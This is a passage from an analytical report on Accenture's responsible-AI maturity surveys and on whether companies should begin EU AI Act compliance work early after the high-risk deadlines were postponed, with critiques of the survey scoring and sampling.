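On these assumptions, a typical company waits five years for value. A company that is already two years into the work and speeds up its investment waits four years in total. One that starts from nothing and compresses five years of investment into three waits three years. But this result largely restates the model's assumption that spending money sooner produces maturity sooner. In practice, a company may not be able to hire people, change its purchasing and rebuild its testing twice as fast just because it has the money.

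The definition of value is generous too, because it counts extra revenue rather than profit. At a 20% margin, a company needs €5 million in extra sales to cover €1 million in costs. The model also does not account for whether the company ever recovers what it spent in earlier years.

The report's company examples describe real results, but these are mainly the results of using AI. Mastercard's fraud detection reportedly stopped $20 billion of fraud, and Allianz Direct, an insurer, grew by about 15% in a year. Accenture credits responsible AI with part of these successes but doesn't compare them with similar systems that lacked it. It also says its own compliance programme contributed to an 800% rise in its generative AI revenue, in a year when demand for generative AI was booming across the market. The report also recommends the platform that Accenture sells with Amazon. It documents its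 sales argument better than the 2022 report did, but provides no stronger evidence that early compliance brings an advantage.

### Budget plans and later spending

In 2022, more than 80% of executives predicted that their companies would commit at least 10% of their AI budgets to meeting regulatory requirements by 2024. But in the survey of early 2024, 42% of companies were devoting more than 10% to responsible AI.

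The wording accounts for some of the gap. A company that spent exactly 10% would count in the first figure but not in the second, and 10% is a likely answer. The samples were also different, and companies surveyed between January and March 2024 still had most of that year to raise their spending. But responsible AI is arguably a broader category than regulatory requirements, which should have made the later figure higher. Many companies therefore probably spent less than they had planned.

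In 2024, 79% of companies said they would pass the 10% mark within two years. Nearly the same share had said in 2022 that they would pass it by 2024. Such plans are therefore weak evidence that competitors are about to spend heavily.

### The case for waiting

Companies that had prepared for the high-risk rules before the EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 paid for work that their competitors could put off. The EU acknowledges in the amending regulation that delays in standards and national arrangements made compliance more burdensome than expected. The European Commission had warned in its proposal that the lack of standards, guidance and compliance tools could significantly raise companies' costs.

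Providers cannot finish some compliance work early. They cannot yet register their Annex III systems because the Commission will not open the EU database until the second half of 2027 (Henning, 2026, *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*). The transitional rule for unchanged older systems also gives providers a reason to wait. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, opposed extending this grace period and asked legislators to make the delays non-renewable.

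The dates could move again, since neither side is satisfied. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, argues in *The AI Omnibus* (2026) that the amendment should never have been proposed and that it undermines the EU's credibility. Euronews (2025) reported that the technology lobby group CCIA welcomed the delay but wanted bolder changes, while BEUC's director general called the proposal deregulation almost exclusively for the benefit of Big Tech. According to Stan's *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026), many companies are also unhappy with the EU's wider campaign to cut red tape, which they find too slow, costly and complicated.

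EDRi's point about credibility also matters for companies. An early mover's advantage depends on the rules taking effect when the EU said they would, and each postponement helps competitors that did nothing to prepare.

### The case for starting now

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) criticises the Act for demanding too much of high-risk systems and calls the changes to it "more cosmetic than real". If she is right, companies face nearly the same work despite the delay, which is a reason to begin it.

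The law firm Steptoe, in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, advises companies not to slow down and to use the extra time for assessment, governance, documentation, testing and monitoring. Bartoletti (2026), in *The AI Act's longer runway is an opportunity to build governance*, similarly argues that governance has to outlast shifting deadlines. Law firms and consultancies earn money when clients start early, so a client should ask for reasons that apply to its own systems.

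The best reason for large companies to start early is the time the work takes. Accenture's own screening and assessment took a year, after a long preparatory phase. A company of similar size that started in December 2026 would finish at about the time the Annex III rules begin, leaving no time to correct systems or complete conformity assessments. A company with three AI tools would not have this problem. The prohibitions and most transparency duties already apply to both companies, so they can wait only on the high-risk rules.

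The choice is easier to make for each task than for the whole programme.

| Work | Likely to keep its value? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| AI inventory | Yes | Every later step depends on it, whatever the deadline |
| Named owners with power to stop a system | Yes | The need does not depend on technical standards |
| Monitoring and logs | Mostly | Nobody can collect last year's data later, though thresholds may change |
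| Classification | Partly | The 2026 amendment has already changed one important definition |
| Technical documentation | Partly | Records of design choices last, but test criteria may not match later standards |
| AI literacy courses | Partly | Training remains useful, but the legal duty is now softer |

Documentation needs the most judgement. A record of where the training data came from will stay useful, but a detailed argument that a system is "accurate" enough may need rewriting once a harmonised standard defines the tests. Smaller companies that paid early for full documentation may also have bought more than they needed. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the amendment simplified documentation duties for small and medium-sized companies and for small mid-caps, the next size up.

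A client can reflect this difference in its contract with a consultancy. It could order the inventory, the assignment of owners and the design records now, and order the final test criteria and conformity file separately. The second order should start when the relevant standard is published or on a fixed date in early 2027, whichever comes first, because the standards may be late again.

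## How Accenture measures readiness, and what its figures show

Since 2022, Accenture has reported that 6%, 2%, 0% and then less than 1% of companies have put responsible AI fully into practice. The figures measure different things, and one of them has no published source.

### Where the 2% comes from

When Accenture expanded its advisory services in May 2024, Arnab Chakraborty said its research showed that only 2% of companies had "fully operationalized" responsible AI. Accenture (2024) repeated the figure that August when it launched the platform it had built with Amazon. Neither announcement gives the sample or the question asked.

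Accenture's case study on its internal programme says the 2% "self-identified", so companies were rating themselves. Accenture's *Make responsible AI pervasive and systematic in the enterprise* adds that another 31% expected to reach the same level within 18 months. These pages don't give a sample either.

Chakraborty came closest to stating the question in an interview with HFS Research, an analyst firm. He said that about six months earlier Accenture had asked executives how far they had prepared and operationalized responsible AI across the enterprise. He was paraphrasing, and his memory of the survey may not be exact, since he said that 96% of executives had called the risks of generative AI a top priority, while in the case study 96% is the share who support some government regulation of AI. Accenture (2023) also gave the regulation version in a statement to the US Senate and credited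 it to its Pulse of Change survey. Accenture didn't mention the 2% there, so the two numbers may come from different surveys even though it presents them as a pair.

One possible source of the 2% figure is a survey of 1,500 executives that Accenture ran in October and November 2023, which would fit the timing in Chakraborty's account. Azagury, Ashraf and colleagues (2024) used the survey in *Reinvention in the age of generative AI*, in which they tell companies to "close the gap on responsible AI". iTnews' *Generative AI, a catalyst for change* describes the respondents as C-suite executives in 10 countries and 19 industries. But none of the four pages with the 2% figure mentions this survey, and the figure is best left out of a business case until Accenture names its source.

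### The 2024 survey with Stanford

The survey of early 2024 is much better documented. Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024) published its questionnaire and scoring rules in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*. An outside firm recruited executives at 1,000 companies with annual revenue of about $500 million or more. The paper describes them as C-suite respondents, though the questionnaire was also open to board members and some heads of AI engineering who report to the C-suite.

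Respondents had to know something about their company's decisions on responsible AI. The researchers excluded companies that did not use AI, and those that neither named any AI risk nor expected AI regulation within five years. The results therefore describe large companies that already had some reason to think about responsible AI, not the small software vendors that the AI Act also regulates.

Accenture gave each company three scores. The first, organizational maturity, covers governance processes, such as sponsorship by top management, risk management and training. The second, operational maturity, covers measures against particular risks, such as bias testing or logging. The third covers measures for generative AI. Accenture weighted the three scores equally and placed each company in one of four stages, leaving out companies with no responsible AI initiatives.

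On the overall score, 8% of companies were setting principles, 78% had established a programme, 14% had put responsible AI into practice, and none had become a "pioneer". The separate scores varied far more than the overall score.

| Score | Two lower stages | In practice | Pioneer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organizational maturity | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| Operational maturity | About 93% | 6% | 0.8% |
| Generative AI maturity | About 87% | 10% | 3% |
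| Combined | 86% | 14% | 0% |

Averaging lets strong governance make up for weak measures. Overall, 14% of companies reached the "practice" stage or higher, but only about 7% reached it on operational maturity, the score for actual measures. So roughly half of the companies that Accenture credits with putting responsible AI into practice had not reached that stage on operational maturity.

The zero is also partly due to Accenture's definition of a pioneer as a company that shapes new standards, works with regulators and affected communities, and has a reputation as a leader in responsible AI. A manufacturer could meet every duty in the AI Act without doing any of this. A more useful result for judging practice is that 19% of companies had scaled more than half of the testing and risk-reducing measures in the survey.

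### How the scoring works

For organizational maturity, respondents chose one of five descriptions for each process. The answers earned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 points, and the company's score is the average. For operational maturity, respondents rated individual measures, 44 in all, on a scale from "not applied" to "fully operationalized". A measure earned 100 points if the company required it for all relevant AI systems and 0 points otherwise. The score is the average over the measures for risks that the company itself had called relevant:

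operational score = 100 × measures fully in place ÷ measures for the risks named

The two scores give different credit for unfinished work. A company still rolling out its risk management framework earns 75 points for that process, while one still rolling out bias testing across its systems earns nothing for that measure. Reuel and colleagues interpret the difference between 9% and 0.8% at the top level as a gap between planning and execution. That gap may well exist, but the scoring would produce some difference even if companies had made equal progress on both.

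A second problem is that the denominator depends on which risks a company names. Suppose a company names only reliability and transparency. The questionnaire lists ten measures for these, and the company has nine fully in place, so it scores 90 and reaches the top level. A second company names several more risks, which raises the number of measures to 30. It has 15 fully in place and scores 50, the middle of the scale, although it has six more measures fully in place than the first company.

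If the first company recognised that its systems could also discriminate, and had none of the five fairness measures in place, its score would fall from 90 to 60, even though its systems would be as safe as before and its managers would understand them better.

This matters because companies named only 4.4 of the 13 listed risks on average, which Accenture takes as a sign that most underestimate their exposure. If Accenture is right, the score is too high for the companies that underestimate their exposure the most. Comparisons between regions are also less reliable, since Asian companies named 4.99 risks on average and North American ones 4.19.

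Companies that named more risks had lower operational scores, by about 0.65 points for each extra risk. The authors suggest that many risks are complex and expensive to manage. Another possible explanation is that companies tend to name the risks they have already dealt with, so each further risk brings in measures they lack. The organizational score, which doesn't depend on the risks named, showed no significant association with their number. This is consistent with the second explanation but doesn't prove it. The association with the operational score is small, since four extra risks go with a score about 2.6 points lower.

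### Does regulation go with higher maturity?

The paper and Accenture's report draw opposite conclusions from the same survey. The paper describes a negative correlation between exposure to regulation and both kinds of maturity, and suggests that regulation complicates the work. Accenture points to strong results in countries such as Singapore and Germany, and thinks their AI policy, investment and regulation probably encourage adoption.

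The paper's result may actually support Accenture. The questionnaire asked whether the company expected to be subject to AI regulation, and numbered the answers as follows:

1. already subject to it
2. within three years
3. within five years
4. no
5. unsure

For each step up the scale used in the analysis, organizational scores were about 2.1 points lower and operational scores about 2.3 points lower. The researchers don't say whether they reversed the scale first. If they used the numbers as printed, the companies already facing regulation had higher scores. Either way, treating "unsure" as the step after "no" would be questionable.

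Accenture's own argument isn't strong either. In its report, Accenture finds no significant differences in maturity between industries, then on the next page attributes banks' and insurers' lead partly to heavy financial regulation. Rich countries with large technology sectors also tend to have both AI policies and well-staffed governance teams. The survey can't show whether the AI Act will make companies more careful.

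### The survey's limits and Accenture's interest in the result

Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that the survey excluded smaller companies, that it used a convenience sample of respondents who selected themselves, and that respondents tend to give socially acceptable answers. Some questions also had no "not applicable" option. The researchers used anonymity and pre-testing to reduce these problems, and they advise caution in applying the results to companies in general.

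These weaknesses distort the results in different directions. Executives who describe their own company generously will raise its score, while the all-or-nothing rule for measures lowers it, so it is hard to say whether 0.8% is too high or too low.

Accenture also sells help with the problem it measures, so a low figure is good for its sales. It states in its report that putting responsible AI first has a "direct impact" on maturity, but its evidence is a correlation: companies that spent more than 10% of their AI budget on responsible AI were twice as likely to reach the top two stages of operational maturity. Companies that care about responsible AI probably spend more on it and also do more about it in other ways.

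Stanford's involvement partly answers this concern. Its researchers helped design the questionnaire, and three of the paper's seven authors were at Stanford, including one of the two first authors. Publishing the method also lets outsiders find problems like the ones above. However, the paper uses five levels instead of four stages and doesn't report the combined result of 8%, 78%, 14% and 0%, which comes from Accenture's own report. Repeating the scoring would also be difficult, because the question numbers in the paper's scoring rules don't match those in its printed questionnaire.

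### Why 6%, 2% and 0% are not a trend

The table shows why the headline figures from 2022 to 2024 can't be treated as a single trend. Without that context, they could suggest that responsible AI declined over the period.

| Figure | Date | Who answered | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 2022 | 850 executives | Companies that Accenture judged to have put responsible AI into practice |
| 2% | Probably late 2023 | Not stated | Companies that called their own responsible AI fully operationalized |
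| 0% | Early 2024 | 1,000 large companies | Top stage of a combined score, without companies that had no initiatives |
| Less than 1% | Late 2024 | More than 1,000 executives | Companies that felt fully prepared to adapt to new AI laws |
| Less than 1% | 2025 | 1,500 companies | Top stage of the maturity index |

Changes in wording affect the narrower results as well. In 2022 Accenture reported that 47% of companies had "defined" or "developed" a framework for managing AI risk. Its 2024 report gives almost the same share, 48%, for two years earlier, but describes those frameworks as "fully-operationalized" and reports a rise to 69%. Writing a framework is much easier than running one, so a reader can't tell how much of the rise is real. The figures for governance models are easier to compare. Nearly 70% of companies lacked a fully operationalized one in 2022, which matches the 31% that Accenture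 later gave as its starting point for a rise to 76%.

The largest apparent increase is in cross-functional teams. In 2022, 4% of companies had one for AI compliance, and in 2024, 51.8% had a "cross-discipline" responsible AI team. The 2022 figure was about who was responsible for compliance, whereas in 2024 respondents could select every structure that existed in their company, and a team that built or tested approaches to responsible AI counted. The share of companies with such teams probably grew, but a thirteenfold increase in two years is unlikely.

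Accenture's survey results are also inconsistent about when companies started on responsible AI. In 2022, 75% of companies had at least parts of it in place. But in the late-2024 survey with Amazon, 72% said they had started less than two years earlier, and another 4% had yet to start. Either the samples differed greatly or executives had changed their definition of starting.

Other consultancies' surveys confirm that the results depend heavily on the definition used. BCG (2021) surveyed more than 1,000 large organisations and put 21% of them in its leading stage. A year later, BCG (2022) and MIT Sloan Management Review reported that just under a quarter had a fully implemented programme, while Accenture's figure that year was 6%.

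### Surveys from 2025 and 2026

The World Economic Forum's *Advancing Responsible AI Innovation* (2025), written with Accenture, contains a second round of the maturity survey, covering 1,500 companies. The share in the "practice" stage rose from 14% to 19%, and less than 1% reached the top stage. The share in the lowest stage also rose, from 8% to 14%, so companies' maturity levels became more spread out.

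The samples were not random and their make-up changed, so the rise from 14% to 19% may not reflect a real change among companies, even though chance alone would rarely produce it in two random samples of this size. North America and Europe supplied 57% of the companies in 2024 and 67% in 2025. The regional results also moved implausibly fast. Latin America had the lowest average organizational score in 2024, yet in 2025 it had the largest share of companies in the top two stages of the combined index, 32%, compared with 14% in North America. The main reason may be that only 104 Latin American companies took part.

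The 2025 results also provide a rough check on the 31% of companies that had expected to implement responsible AI fully within 18 months. If that figure dates from late 2023, the 18 months ended in mid-2025. Even allowing for the different definitions, executives seem to have been far too optimistic.

In February 2026, the World Economic Forum's *Businesses aren't prioritizing AI governance. Here's why that holds them back* stated that fewer than 1% of "organizations" had fully operationalized responsible AI. The survey behind this figure covered only companies, 1,500 in total, and its top stage requires a company to anticipate future risks and involve outside stakeholders.

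EY (2025), a competitor of Accenture, has also published a responsible AI survey. EY presents responsible AI as a source of revenue growth and competitive advantage, which is also Accenture's sales argument. The survey is therefore a second opinion from a firm with a similar commercial interest.

Accenture's newest measure uses "readiness" in a different sense. *Europe Accelerates in AI Race But a Growing Divide Threatens Progress*, a June 2026 press release, introduced Accenture's AI Progress Barometer, which ranks about 3,000 of the world's largest companies by their ability to get value from AI. European companies averaged 43.1 out of 100 and North American ones 48.9. A low score would be a poor reason to buy AI Act advice, because responsible AI is one item within one of the barometer's four parts, alongside items such as cloud technology and job postings for AI staff. The scores are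 also relative, so a company can improve its controls and still fall if its competitors move faster.

### What the surveys leave out about the AI Act

None of these surveys measures compliance with the AI Act, though some people have used them as if they did. In 2022 Accenture described its 6% as prepared for coming regulatory changes, and insideBIGDATA's *New Accenture Research on Responsible AI Reveals How Organizations Can Prepare* (2022) reported that only 6% were "fully prepared". The Act was still a proposal, so nobody could have been fully prepared for its final text. The late-2024 question about new AI laws is closer, but it covered how prepared executives felt for five years of legislation.

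The 2024 questionnaire includes some measures that resemble duties under the Act, such as logging, documentation and checks on data. But it has no questions about whether a company has classified its systems, runs a prohibited one or has completed a conformity assessment. Within the operational score, a carbon impact statement counts as much as logging, which the Act requires for high-risk systems. A company could still score well while using banned emotion recognition on its staff. One that uses only spam filters could score zero even though it has almost no duties under the Act.

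One result does point to a legal risk. In the 2024 survey, 88% of companies agreed that the developers of foundation models, not the organisations using them, would be responsible for reducing the risks of generative AI. But companies that build on or use these models have their own duties under the Act, and an executive who holds this view may not have assigned anyone to carry them out.

A company can get better figures for its own planning from its AI inventory than from any of these surveys. A company with 12 high-risk systems, for example, might find that it has checked the classification of nine against the amended Act, named someone with the power to stop the system for seven, and collected the documents its role requires for four. It can then see which systems still need work, and a lawyer or auditor can check each figure.
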